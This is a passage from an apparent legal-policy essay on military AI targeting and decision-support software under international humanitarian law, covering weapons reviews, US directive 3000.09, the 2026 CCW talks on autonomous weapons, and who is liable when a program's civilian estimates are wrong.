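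Even if Article 36 does not cover a program, the force must take precautions when it uses the program in an attack. The main difference is timing. A review before purchase lets the force reject the program or restrict its use, for example by barring its population estimates in districts with many displaced families. Officers who first learn of a defect mid-campaign have fewer choices.

Reviewers also have to ask different questions about software than about a bomb. Few programs are unlawful in every possible use, so general approval would mean little. Reviewers would need to specify the task, the data and the checks that people must perform, and repeat the review after major updates. The experts' 2025 draft recommended a new review when a modification significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

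Article 36 binds only the parties to the treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes a similar duty. The United States is not a party but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974. Türkiye, also not a party, told the UN experts on 4 September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations, according to a UN transcript.

### Whether a force must use a tool that would save lives

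The duty to take feasible precautions can be an argument for using software, although most of the legal debate is about limiting it. If a program already installed at headquarters would find families that the analysts miss, a staff that leaves it switched off seems to be neglecting a feasible precaution. The ICRC accepts that well-designed software may help commanders assess the available information. The UN General Assembly recognised in resolution 80/57 that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. Neither body declares a duty to use such tools.

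Precision-guided weapons provide the closest precedent. Under the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, a force has no general obligation to use them, but in some situations it cannot meet its duty to minimise harm without them. By the same reasoning, a state need not own a particular software program, but its commanders may have to use one that they have.

Whether a force must use such a tool depends on how much time and military advantage it would lose by doing so. In the earlier example, an alarm for passers-by sounded in 114 of 1,000 strikes and was correct in 16 of them. If each alarm delays a strike by five minutes, the delays total nine and a half hours across all 1,000 strikes. A force would struggle to call that impracticable for strikes planned days ahead, but five minutes may be too long when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire.

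The argument also requires evidence that the tool reduces harm when its intended users operate it. A detector that works well in a laboratory might make crews less watchful. If nobody has tested for this effect, a commander could reasonably decline to rely on the detector, though a government that already owns the tool and never tests it would have a weak excuse for not using it.

It is harder to derive a duty to buy such tools. Planners cannot use a program their government never acquired, so a rich state could avoid a duty to use one by choosing not to buy it. But a general duty to buy the best available software would put poorer states in breach before they had carried out any attack. The duty of constant care probably requires something in between, such as a serious effort to fix a known cause of civilian deaths when the state can afford to.

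None of this creates a duty to use software that classifies attacks as proportionate, since nobody can measure whether its classifications are right. A duty to use a tool also does not oblige an officer to follow its output. An officer should have a reason for overruling a warning about civilians, but needs no justification under IHL for refusing a recommendation to attack, because IHL never requires a force to attack.

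### American rules

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which may find and rank targets but leave the selection to an operator, are exempt from these approvals.

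The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it seems not to cover separate decision-support software, even when the software proposes hundreds of targets. Other Pentagon policies on AI may apply, but a program that influences a whole campaign can avoid a review that a single autonomous missile would need. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and notes that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released the revision by late September.

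Congress could set firmer limits, since a later defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but that provision does not cover conventional strikes. By July 2026, senators were taking steps to regulate and restrict how the defence department develops and uses AI. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds important gaps in the protection these efforts would give civilians.

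A statute's effect on proportionality decisions depends largely on whether it covers the software that prepares them. A law that only required a human to authorise lethal force would have changed little at Minab if, as Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate, humans already make those decisions. Requiring someone to check the age of the intelligence, or a civilian-harm specialist to review the site, would have addressed the reported failures more directly.

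### The talks in Geneva

The main international negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that normally decide by consensus. The negotiations cover only autonomous weapons, so they exclude software that lists targets for an officer to choose from. Dorsey and Bo therefore urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

The boundary is not always obvious. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the expert group said that a system's capability counts, whatever its designers intended. By that test, an air-defence system with a fully automatic mode would seem to qualify even if its crew usually fires it manually. He also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that the attacker's personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the system selects. A weapon set to attack any tank in a sector would fall under the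 second case.

The experts' 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law, including the proportionality rule. It proposed human assessment of legal obligations, limits on the area, duration and number of attacks, a way to switch the weapon off in time, and measures against automation bias. An earlier version had put the phrase about human judgement and control in the part on existing law. According to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, the chair moved it to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move makes it harder to cite the phrase as a statement of what IHL already requires.

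In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* urged states to keep the draft's requirements and add two restrictions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that still classified the bus as a military objective would hit civilians. The second restriction would also rule out an autonomous attack on the apartment block, which is a military objective only because of how the enemy is using it.

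The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, but only after removing several safeguards. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation and criticism from Human Rights Watch, attributes the changes to American and Russian diplomats, who spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Adopted report |
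|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Included | Included |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Included | Removed |
| Traceable and explainable operation | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | Included | Removed |

These deletions do not change existing law, and a commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects still cannot assess whether the expected harm is excessive. But the deleted provisions would have given reviewers something definite to check. "Judgement and control" is much vaguer, and states already interpret it differently. Türkiye stated that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to choose its form, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High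 Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

In the chair's account of the final report, the phrase has become "control and human judgment", a word order that leaves open whether the control must be human. Human Rights Watch had asked the experts, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to make "human" apply to both control and judgment. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it nevertheless judged the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

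The review conference that ended on 21 November 2026 did not start those negotiations. It gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. On 24 November, its president took the case to the Security Council in a statement whose title calls for the conduct of hostilities to stay within the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

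The General Assembly offers another route because it does not need consensus. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can adopt a treaty text by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. A treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined, which might not include those with the most advanced weapons.

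Any of these routes could still leave decision-support software unregulated. Davidovic argues that some agents built on language models cannot meet a requirement of human judgement and control. She considers a ban on using them to combine battlefield data and manage battles, but rejects it as unrealistic. A rule requiring disclosure of which data such agents merged or discarded might be easier to agree on, though the removal of traceability from the September text is not encouraging.

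### Responsibility for wrong advice

Suppose a program reports that three people are in an apartment block. The commander judges three deaths acceptable and approves a strike, which kills twenty people because the program missed several families. The commander, the state and the developer would face different legal tests.

The commander has a good defence if the program had performed well in similar districts, other sources agreed with it and nothing suggested that more people were inside. The defence is much weaker if an analyst had warned that the program undercounts displaced families. Ignoring the warning could breach the duty to take precautions but might not be a war crime under the Rome Statute, which requires the attacker to know that the harm would be clearly excessive. A military court could still punish the commander for negligence under national law.

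The commander's superiors may also be responsible. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be liable for crimes by forces under their control if they should have known of the crimes and failed to act. But this doctrine applies only if someone has committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one. If a general issued defective software to officers who used it in good faith, any liability would have to rest on the general's own decision to issue it.

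A state can be responsible for a violation even if no one is convicted. Article 91 of *Additional Protocol I* makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The state remains responsible even if it blames its software. Someone must still show that the state broke a rule, and a reasonable mistake about the number of residents may not break the proportionality rule.

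That could leave a gap when different people know different things. The procurement office may know that the program misses one family in five in crowded districts, while the commander has seen only the figure of three. Each may have acted reasonably on what they knew, but it would be strange if the state could then plead ignorance of its own test results. The better view is that the duty to take feasible precautions falls on the state as a whole, which failed in that duty by not warning the commander.

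Victims may still have no court in which to argue this. Relatives of people killed in the 2009 air strike near Kunduz sued Germany for compensation. The Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2016, holding that German law on official liability did not cover combat operations abroad.

Developers are further removed from the strike. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, raises the possibility that providers of AI targeting systems could be complicit in war crimes. The Rome Statute lets the International Criminal Court try individuals but not companies. A person is liable for aiding a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. That would be difficult to prove against an engineer who wanted the program to count families correctly. Another provision covers people who knowingly contribute to a crime by a group with a common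 purpose. It might apply to a supplier who kept supporting a system after learning that a force was using it to attack civilians.

Civil claims against developers face their own obstacles. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system, alleging design defects. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court dismissed the claims against both because they arose from combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

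Even outside combat, American suppliers of military equipment have a defence under the 1988 Supreme Court case *Boyle v. United Technologies*. It protects a supplier from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives developers a reason to disclose known error rates but much less reason to look for other errors, so a government that wants other errors measured has to require testing in the contract.
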